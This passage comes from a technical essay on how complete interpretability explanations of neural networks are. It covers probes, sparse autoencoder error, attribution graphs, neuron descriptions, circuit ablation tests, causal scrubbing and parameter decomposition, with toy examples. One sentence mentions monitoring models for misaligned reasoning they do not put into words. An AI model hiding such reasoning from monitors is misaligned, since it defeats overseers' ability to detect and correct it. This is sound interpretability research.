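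*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) makes a broader claim on weaker evidence. In models that also process sound and video, setting the most important number in the sink's keys to zero reduced attention to the sink and worsened performance. The paper treats this as evidence that the keys carry meaningful information, but it shows only that they matter, and deleting r from the first example would matter just as much. To find out whether a sink carries information about the input, researchers need to exchange its state between inputs and see whether the output changes accordingly. An attention map cannot be used to tell, because Fesser and colleagues' two groups look alike on one.

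### One constant for prose and another for code

Tuomi's direction is constant only for a given kind of text, which raises a different doubt. The cosine between the average directions for two separate samples of prose was 0.97–0.98, but it was 0.76–0.84 between prose and computer code, and at most 0.05 between prose and a single repeated token. In the untrained copy of Phi-2, the averages for prose and code were almost identical, so the model learned to separate them.

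A researcher who records the component's activity only on prose will find it nearly constant. If half the texts are code, the activity may differ between code and prose, and so carry up to one bit of information about which kind a text is. Tuomi also found that simple surface properties of the text together predict about 11% of the component's variation within ordinary text. By the loosest standard, then, the component's activity represents something about the input.

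The network may not use that information. The average for code should differ from the average for prose in any model that represents brackets, indentation or variable names, because those features are active more often in code. Phi-2's neurons might respond only to what the two averages share. A direct test would replace the average direction for prose with the one for code while the model processes prose. If neurons then started to fire as they do on code, the direction would be a coarse representation of the kind of text. If firing stayed the same, the part of the direction that sets the thresholds would be a better candidate for a contentless stage than the whole direction. Tuomi's replacement directions did not include the one for code.

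## What probes and learned features leave unexplained in trained models

Tuomi found the role of Phi-2's average direction by deliberately testing it. To judge whether an explanation of a trained model is complete, we also need to estimate how much it leaves out when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers can measure this only indirectly, by comparing what a probe finds with what an intervention changes, or by running a network on activations rebuilt from features and seeing how much worse it performs. These comparisons show that current methods leave a good deal unexplained, and some give clues about whether the missing part has content.

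### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network uses it to produce its answer. Huang and Chang took a 12-layer model pretrained on photographs and trained it to count shapes. They made 1,000 images, each containing one to ten black shapes, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. They used three quarters of the images for training. The trained model counted perfectly, including on the images not used for training.

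Huang and Chang ran the model on two images, one containing a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and the other containing only A. The correct counts are 2 and 1. They copied the activations of certain tokens from one run into the other at a single layer and checked whether the answer changed. In early layers, copying B's activations into the second run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's activations did the same, although A is in both images. In the final layers, only copying the CLS token's activations changed the answer.

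They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe accuracy on object tokens | low | rising, but imprecise | above 90% |
| copying the token of an object that is in both images | no effect | changes the answer | no effect |
| probe accuracy on the CLS token | low | above 90% | above 90% |
| copying the CLS token | no effect | no effect | changes the answer |

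The final-layer object tokens contain the count, but the answer no longer depends on them. The architecture partly guarantees this, because no information can move from an object token to the CLS token after the last attention step. Researchers had already found unused information of this sort in language models. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that probes could recover grammatical properties from models even when those properties did not help with the tasks the models were trained on. Amnesic probing was developed at about the same time in response to the same problem.

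The middle-layer object tokens affect the answer, yet a probe recovers little from them. They still have content on any theory of content that requires only information. The two images are identical except for B, so the activations at A can differ between the runs only because of B. They must differ, because copying identical activations would change nothing. The token for A therefore carries some information about B, even though the probe did not recover a count from it.

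Results with more objects suggest why. In one test, Huang and Chang removed two squares from an image of a rectangle and two squares, so that the model answered 1. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the original run raised the answer to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3. Copying the tokens for the rectangle and one square still gave only 2. Perhaps each object token holds a rough or partial count, and later attention steps combine these counts. A probe that predicts the exact total from one token would then do badly.

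Each probe also had only 750 training examples, one token per image. Each token has 768 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of its training set. The CLS probe did well with the same amount of data, so the count must at least be easier to extract from the CLS token. Nonlinear probes, or probes that read several object tokens together, would better test what the middle layers contain.

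This kind of mismatch between probing and patching will therefore probably help researchers find content they haven't decoded, but it can't help them find a constant like the toy's third number, because that number is the same in both runs.

### What an autoencoder fails to rebuild

A probe looks for one property, whereas a sparse autoencoder is supposed to account for a whole activation. Its shortfall is therefore something we can calculate. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the error as

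e = h − (b + Dz),

where h is the activation, z the list of feature strengths, D the dictionary of directions and b a fixed list added to every reconstruction. Researchers usually report the average squared size of e as a share of the variance of h.

Since variance is a poor guide to importance, they also report loss recovery:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original),

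where each L is a loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, and L_removed is the loss with the activation set to zero. This score can be flattering. Suppose the three losses are 12, 2.3 and 2. The autoencoder recovers 97% of the loss, but the model's perplexity rises from 7.4 to 10.0.

In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the original activations. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of the compute used for GPT-4. The lost performance could include many of the skills that separate a large model from a much smaller one.

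In an online note, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suggests that the same small change in output could hide the loss of much more internal structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, so the problem may get worse as models improve. If someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, he suggests, the rest might still get the most common predictions roughly right. His percentages are only illustrations, but the argument applies to any measure that averages over ordinary text, where most tokens are easy to predict.

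The error is partly systematic. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstructions disturbed GPT-2's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as random changes of the same size. Later that year, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation. The rest seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and they suspected that the autoencoder itself introduced some of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one way this can happen. An autoencoder applies the same quick calculation to every input, so it may miss the best combination of features even when its dictionary contains those features. Error that arises this way comes from the autoencoder and is not evidence about what the network represents.

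A dictionary can also hide a property without any error. Suppose it has one feature for cities and another for Paris. If the Paris feature comes to include everything the network represents about cities, the city feature stays off when the text mentions Paris. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this absorption and warn against treating an inactive feature as absent information. Missing features are a problem on a larger scale. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recall that Anthropic extracted about 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and believed the complete set to be orders of magnitude larger. They add that nobody has precisely defined a complete set. Without a definition, researchers can report that a larger dictionary finds more features but not what fraction of the total it has found.

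### Keeping the error during an experiment

The error also complicates tests of what features do. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the toy model has a feature for pleasantness but none for negation, and b = (0, 0, 1). After attention, the activation for "not good" is (1, 2, 1). The autoencoder rebuilds it as (0, 2, 1), so the error is (1, 0, 0). A researcher then raises the pleasantness feature from 2 to 3.

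| What the MLP receives | Final pleasantness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| original activation, (1, 2, 1) | −2 | unfavourable |
| feature raised, error kept, (1, 3, 1) | −3 | unfavourable |
| feature raised, error dropped, (0, 3, 1) | 1 | favourable |

If the researcher drops the error, the verdict changes because negation has disappeared, and the pleasantness feature gets the credit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the features,

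h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

which leaves the error in place. In this example, the error contains exactly the content that the dictionary lacks. If someone added a negation feature, the error would fall to zero on every phrase, but the third number would still have no feature, because b supplies it.

Even a careful edit to a network's activations can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use, a point Lamsiyah and colleagues take from work by Makelov and others. Suppose an activation has two components, c and d. In ordinary runs, c is 1 or −1 depending on some property, and d is always 0. Later layers respond to d but ignore c, so c does not affect the output. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, in which c and d increase together, from a run with c = 1 into a run with c = −1. This changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because d is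 now 1, but the researcher may conclude that the diagonal direction carries the property to the output, and so overestimate what that feature explains.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a newer method, the J-lens, to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They find these concepts alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. The J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to a passage that the researcher Pranav Viswanath quotes. Viswanath split concept directions in a Llama model into the part that the J-lens covers and the part it doesn't. When Viswanath injected the uncovered part, the model denied that anything had happened, though the injection did have effects. This suggests that at least some of the activity that the J-lens misses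 has content that the model can't report, so not all of it should be treated as processing without representations.

### Error nodes and fixed attention

An autoencoder's error concerns one activation, but explaining a prediction requires connecting many activations, and small errors in early layers can grow as later layers process them. Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model for an 18-layer network without correcting any errors. To exclude words that are easy to guess, they used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of these prompts.

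Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back, as error nodes, when they draw a graph for a prompt. The graphs are too large to read in full, with about a hundred active features per token and sometimes millions of connections. The team prunes them, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

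One of their better cases is the sum 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments support the idea that the paths are separate, but the graph doesn't predict everything that happens along them.

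The graphs leave out more than the error nodes show, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed. They asked a model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly added "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute a letter, but "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where the model attends. If so, the graph omits a step without marking it with an error node, because the frozen patterns exactly match the model's own on this prompt.

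Their validation experiments have the same limitation. When they change a feature to see whether its effects match the graph, they keep attention as it was in the normal run. A feature that worked only by redirecting attention would appear to do nothing in both the graph and the experiment, and the match would wrongly seem to confirm the graph.

### Explaining where a model attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill this gap. They explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to the graphs. This is possible because an attention score multiplies something from one token by something from another. Let x be the activation at the token that receives information, y the activation at a token that might supply it, and W a matrix that combines the head's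 query and key weights. The score is

s = xᵀWy.

If x is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y a sum of features gⱼ with strengths cⱼ, then

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ),

so each pair of features contributes a separate amount. Take the earlier text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a feature for that word might have strength 2. At "Sally", a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" might have strength 3. If the matrix gives this pair a weight of 1, it adds 6 to the score, which helps to explain why the model looks back to "Sally".

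Such an account can still leave out part of the score, because features never rebuild x and y perfectly and multiplication widens the gap. If features supply 90% of what the head responds to in each token, pairs of features supply only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. The rest involves an error on at least one side. The softmax also makes the weight on "Sally" depend on the scores of its competitors, so explaining that weight requires explaining those scores too.

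Attention sinks get high scores partly because the queries of most tokens share a component. An autoencoder may put this component into the fixed list b, in which case a sum over pairs of features would leave it out. Researchers can make the sum exact by including b as an extra term on each side, but that term will not represent anything about the text.

Other methods take only part of this step. The multitoken transcoders described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread can learn features that combine information from several tokens, but they move that information using weighted mixtures of the original model's attention patterns, so they don't explain those patterns. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, that researchers lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular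 token. They divide the space that queries and keys share into small, interpretable components, and find that attention scores are high when query and key features align within one of them. This may be a more natural way to describe attention than pairs of autoencoder features. Like Kamath and colleagues' method, it doesn't explain the softmax comparison.

### A return to single neurons

Much of what remains unexplained comes from replacing parts of the network with something else, so some researchers have gone back to studying the network's own neurons. The field had mostly given up on them because a single neuron often responds to inputs that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this impression came mostly from poor tools and a few misread examples. The best-known example is a neuron in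 an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Some of that increase reflects a change in the standard, a point thezvi makes in *I Can See Everything* about the rise from 1.7% to 90%.

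Work by other teams makes the broader claim more believable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, but adds the name "John" each time. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

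In one experiment on how neurons store facts, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be readable.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, reports the most detailed test so far. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For the stronger activations, AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, so a second test is more informative. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong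 activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that an ideal replacement of this kind would have repaired.

That is impressive for a short description in ordinary words, but it leaves 27% of the repairable damage unrepaired for a typical neuron. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of replacing thousands of neurons at once, when errors could add up as they did in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model. Bushnaq's argument applies to the 2.9% too, because a small average loss could include large losses on rare or difficult text.

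### Do better units leave less out?

In one respect neurons clearly do. The output of an MLP is exactly

y = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + b_out,

where nᵢ is a neuron's value and wᵢ the direction it writes. There is no reconstruction error, so there is nothing for an error node to stand in for. Neurons are also parts of the original network, which avoids the problem of a transcoder that gets the right output by steps the network never takes. If most neurons really can be described briefly, a large part of what autoencoders left unexplained was content they had failed to capture.

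But a list of parts can be exact without fully explaining how they work. The label "a negated pleasant word" perfectly predicts which of the toy model's four phrases will switch its neuron on, so it would score perfectly in Tigges and colleagues' tests, but it leaves out the third number. Similarly, someone could describe every neuron in Phi-2 correctly without mentioning the average direction that keeps most of them off. Descriptions of neurons also don't explain attention patterns, because the neurons are all in the MLPs.

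IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of its examples still look mixed. According to the Hindustan Times, he also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, so checking every combination is infeasible.

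Cammarata's answer to such worries is that understanding accumulates. Each explanation has to fit the ones around it, as in a crossword, so mistakes become easier to notice as more of the network is explained. It is reasonable to hope that this will catch wrong labels, but it works less well for a missing constant, because a constant is compatible with any labels the neighbouring neurons have. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so a missing constant could show up as a difference between the actual input and the sum of the contributions a researcher has identified. For "very good", negation and pleasantness contribute 0 and 2 to the toy's neuron, but the actual total is 0, which leaves −2 to explain. Researchers lose this check if they subtract averages first or look only at the largest contributions.

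Fewer people may now be working towards such a full account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety in the near term, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency and don't imply that a complete explanation is impossible. A monitor can be useful if it detects the right content often enough, even when much of the surrounding computation remains unexplained.

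## Analyses that could expose a missing stage

A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation of the network, but a claim to have a complete explanation needs a test it could fail. Researchers have devised several such tests, and each can reveal some omissions but not others. An explanation might leave out (a) a state that never varies, (b) an operation that exists only in the weights, (c) content that the method failed to read, or (d) a state that carries information but doesn't count as a representation under a strict theory.

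### Damaging a circuit and the model together

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something in a sentence. If a text mentions Mary and John visiting a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. They measured performance, F, as the average gap between the model's scores for the two names. F was 3.56 for the whole model and only 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, with every other head held at an average value.

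A circuit can do a task well and still omit much of what the model uses, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit C, they wanted a small value of

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where M is the whole model. Suppose a model has two routes, A and B, and gives the right answer (1) if at least one of them works. A researcher has found only A.

| Removed from both | Circuit {A} | Model | Difference |
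|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit and the model agree until the researcher removes A. The model can then still use B, while the circuit has nothing left.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small differences. But when they built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that made the difference largest, they found a difference of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal score. The circuit was therefore incomplete. The test didn't reveal what was missing, because the damaging subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

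The test also covered only part of the model. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place, although removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task. Both sides of the comparison included whatever those MLPs contribute, so their contribution could not produce a difference.

Many researchers now use a less demanding test: they remove the circuit and check whether the behaviour collapses. Korznikov and colleagues did this in their small model with known features. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. But the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability when those eleven were set to zero, so something outside the circuit also supports the answer.

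### Why averages hide a constant

Now suppose the model with two routes also needs a state r, which is 1 on every input, and its answer is

(A or B) × r.

A researcher has found both routes but not r. If removing a component means replacing it with its average, the circuit without r still has r = 1. The circuit and the model then give the same answer whichever routes the researcher removes:

| Removed | Circuit {A, B}, with r at its average | Model |
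|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Trying every subset would not help, since the difference is 0 in all four rows. The circuit would fail immediately under zero ablation, because r would be 0.

Wang and colleagues chose averages partly because of this effect. They explained that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average as an implicit bias term. The choice was sensible for a study of how the model picks a name, but it means that their test leaves a constant like r in place as background.

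Averaging over different inputs can help with states that are constant only within the task. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues removed this information by averaging over sentences with three different names. Averaging over ordinary sentences would not remove a state that is the same on all of them.

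### Causes that hide one another

The two routes in the example resemble what researchers have found in real models. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, F fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name. The researchers included eight of these "backup name movers" in the circuit and suspected that they resulted from training with dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during the recall of facts increased the effect of another, even in a model trained without dropout.

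This is called self-repair, and it is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed it, but removing them still caused a small loss. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layers to compensate for them, only the final rescaling and the readout. Some self-repair therefore doesn't need a backup component.

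In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, Billy's rock is a backup, and we can discover its importance by stopping Suzy. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle breaks even if we stop one child, so an experimenter who stops one child at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Mueller noted that, as of 2024, researchers had found backups in large language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous causes.

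One remedy is to run the experiment in both directions, spoiling one component in a normal run and restoring one component in a spoiled run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, where they describe connections in a circuit as AND gates, OR gates and sums.

| How A and B combine | Spoil A or B in a normal run | Restore A or B in a spoiled run |
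|---|---|---|
| A and B | the output changes | nothing changes |
| A or B | nothing changes | the output changes |
| A + B | the output changes | the output changes |

The combination also shows how the components work together, because a pair that only restoration detects must be an OR gate. In language models, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. They attribute incompleteness largely to OR gates, which is plausible for the cases they study. But if the spoiled values come from another text, the method cannot find r in either direction, because r has the same value in both texts.

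*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a known circuit and looks for components that become important only afterwards. It concludes that explaining a self-repairing model requires describing how responsibility shifts when the circuit fails. That requirement is reasonable for predicting the effects of damage, but it is less clear that an explanation of the undamaged model should include these backup components.

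*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate for an ablation is present all along, as a fixed coefficient. Suppose one component adds p to the output and a later one adds 4 − 0.5p. On an input where p is 3, the later component adds 2.5 and the total is 5.5. Zero ablation sets p to 0, which raises the later contribution to 4, so the total falls by 1.5 instead of the 3 it would lose without compensation. Mean ablation sets p to its average, say 2, which raises the later contribution to 3, so the total falls by 0.5 instead of 1. The later component follows the same rule in every run, with no separate response to damage, and the two ablations differ only in how much they change p. On this view, the later component is part of the undamaged computation, and a complete explanation has to include it.

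Even without redundancy, an output can fail to depend on one of its causes. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducks. He would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so his survival doesn't depend on it. Similarly, a component can shape an intermediate state that matters for the output without the output depending on the component.

In Mueller's example from Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, in which a feature for "the next item in a sequence" appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of on the final prediction. This revealed features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The earlier search had missed all these stages because it measured effects only on the output.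 However, if researchers search for the causes of every intermediate state, the explanation soon becomes too large to read.

### Swapping everything that shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher draws a simple graph of what the network supposedly computes and matches its nodes to parts of the network. A program then makes every swap of activations that should be harmless if the graph is right.

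Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers. According to the explanation, part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, and part D computes whether either check succeeded. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), the program may give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Any part the explanation leaves out gets its activation from a random input. The program works backwards from the output and repeats this at each node, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If performance falls, the network was using something the explanation omits.

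Causal scrubbing would expose the error in the cross-layer transcoder's account of Lange and colleagues' two-step network. According to that account, the final neuron i does not depend on the first-layer neurons e, f, g and h. Causal scrubbing could therefore replace the values of all four with their values on a random input. The original expression is true for a quarter of inputs, so the network would give the right answer ¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾ = 62.5% of the time, down from 100%.

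Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. An explanation of three important heads, with details of how two of them work, recovered 88% of the model's performance. Adding details about the third head lowered the figure to 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence. That account recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three tokens instead of one and to include several other routes for information.

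Those numbers are useful because they show how much a familiar explanation had left out. A high score is less conclusive. If a network has a rule of thumb and a second mechanism that restrains it, the second mechanism lowers performance on inputs where the rule is right. An explanation that omits this mechanism can therefore perform better on those inputs, which can hide a loss from another omission. The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

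The constant r stays the same, since its value on a random input is also 1. Redwood Research intended this, because they wanted to test whether a component carries task-relevant information about the particular input, while allowing that the network might depend on the component's usual range of values. A perfect score therefore means the explanation has found the relevant information, but the network may still need constants that the explanation doesn't mention.

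Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had supported several explanations of toy models, including one of a network that does modular arithmetic.

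### Taking the weights apart

All these tests change activations and leave the weights alone. Parameter decomposition, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), instead tries to divide the weights into pieces that each do one job. Older methods such as singular value decomposition also divide a weight matrix, but the paper points out that they can't separate mechanisms in superposition, where a layer holds more mechanisms than it has dimensions. For example, a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions, even if it implements three mechanisms.

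The first version used pieces as large as the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that these pieces were trained to add up to the original weights while only a few were active on each example. Its successor in 2025 used smaller pieces and learned to predict which ones each input needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed this into VPD.

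VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece reads the part of the activation along v and writes the result along u, and Δ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The program may then multiply the piece by any number m from g to 1. It can remove a piece with g = 0 completely or partly, but must leave a piece with g = 1 alone. Training minimises

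β₁L_worst + β₂L_random + β₃L_few + β₄L_rare + β₅L_Δ.

L_random measures how much the model's predictions change when the program picks the multipliers at random. L_worst measures the same change when the program searches for the most damaging multipliers allowed. L_few keeps the number of important pieces small, L_rare discourages pieces that are important on many inputs, and L_Δ keeps the remainder small. The β constants set the weight of each term.

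The worst-case search addresses some of the failures described above. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary test might wrongly suggest that neither matters. VPD's search can remove just one, which reveals that each matters. The search also penalises memorisation. A decomposition could memorise the training data by using a separate set of weights for every example, each giving the right answer on its own example, and putting whatever was left over into one more piece. It would reproduce the network perfectly on each example if all the other pieces were switched off, but switching some back on would usually ruin the answer.

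In the toy model of negation, for example, such an analysis could describe an operation that no activation represents. The model's neuron weights the three numbers at a word by 2, 1 and −2.

| Phrase | Negation × 2 | Pleasantness × 1 | Third number × −2 | Sum | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| "very good" | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
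| "very bad" | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

If the three weights form one piece, the network needs that piece only for "not good", because shrinking or removing it leaves the neuron at 0 for the other phrases. If the third weight were a separate piece, the network would need it for "very good", because removing it alone would raise the neuron's value to 2 and flip the verdict. VPD's penalties therefore favour keeping the weights together. Another piece, on the output side, writes −2 times the neuron's value to the pleasantness number. Together the two pieces contain most of the rule "reverse if negated", including the constant's part.

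A researcher has to read the weights to benefit from this, because the label "a negated pleasant word" would still omit the constant. The weights also don't include the neuron's cut-off at zero. Without it, the neuron's value would be −4 for "very bad", and the network would classify the phrase as favourable.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that, in toy models with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms in superposition and mechanisms spread over several neurons, heads or layers. They used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. One responded to verbs such as "is" and interacted with a piece that responded to "it" at an earlier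 position, so the decomposition can help explain why the model attends to particular positions.

The result is still some way from a complete account. Removing only Δ raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72, but keeping only the pieces marked as important raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the model had achieved after 8–12% of its training. Some combination of supposedly unimportant pieces can also destroy the model's predictions. In a search for damaging multipliers, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320, so 20 steps were too few to find the worst case.

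Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to such attacks, because a clever search can add up tiny side effects of weights that the model is not really using. They say they don't know how much resistance is enough. They also consider their explanations incomplete in a more basic way, because nobody could compute the model's output from their graphs alone. The graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but to compute the output, researchers would also have to describe how pieces interact at a nonlinearity such as the toy's cut-off.

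In the most recent version, *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reach larger models by relaxing the test. They link each piece of a matrix to one feature of the activations, and train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions. They treated all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They then asked a language model to pick out which of five texts did not belong to a piece, where guessing would score 20%. The language model scored 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. With VPD's pieces it scored 20% and 22%, so VPD seems not to work on these models yet.

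Cao and colleagues left out VPD's ablation terms, which had mixed or harmful effects on their results. Leaving them out probably makes the pieces easier to interpret, but those terms would help expose two pieces that cancel out. Linking pieces to features also brings back a weakness of autoencoders. Only about 32 pieces are active at each token, so a piece that handled a constant would take up one of those places at every token.

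### States that a recurrent network returns to

A recurrent network applies the same weights again and again to its own previous state. Researchers can therefore ask where the state goes if nothing new arrives. A fixed point is a state h that the network leaves unchanged,

h = f(h, x),

for a given input x. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable.

Consider a network with one unit, whose next state is tanh(2h + x), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, it has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. The unit can remember whether the last strong pulse was positive or negative:

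| Starting from 0.96 | After the pulse | One step later | Two steps later | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulse of −1 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| pulse of −3 | −0.80 | −0.92 | −0.95 | −0.96 |

The stable points have content by the working definition, since a probe could read the last strong pulse from them and changing the state changes the memory. The point at 0 instead determines which pulses are strong enough to change the memory, because any state above 0 climbs back to 0.96 and any state below it falls to −0.96. But the network in the table is never at 0, so a list of the states it visits would omit the point that explains its behaviour.

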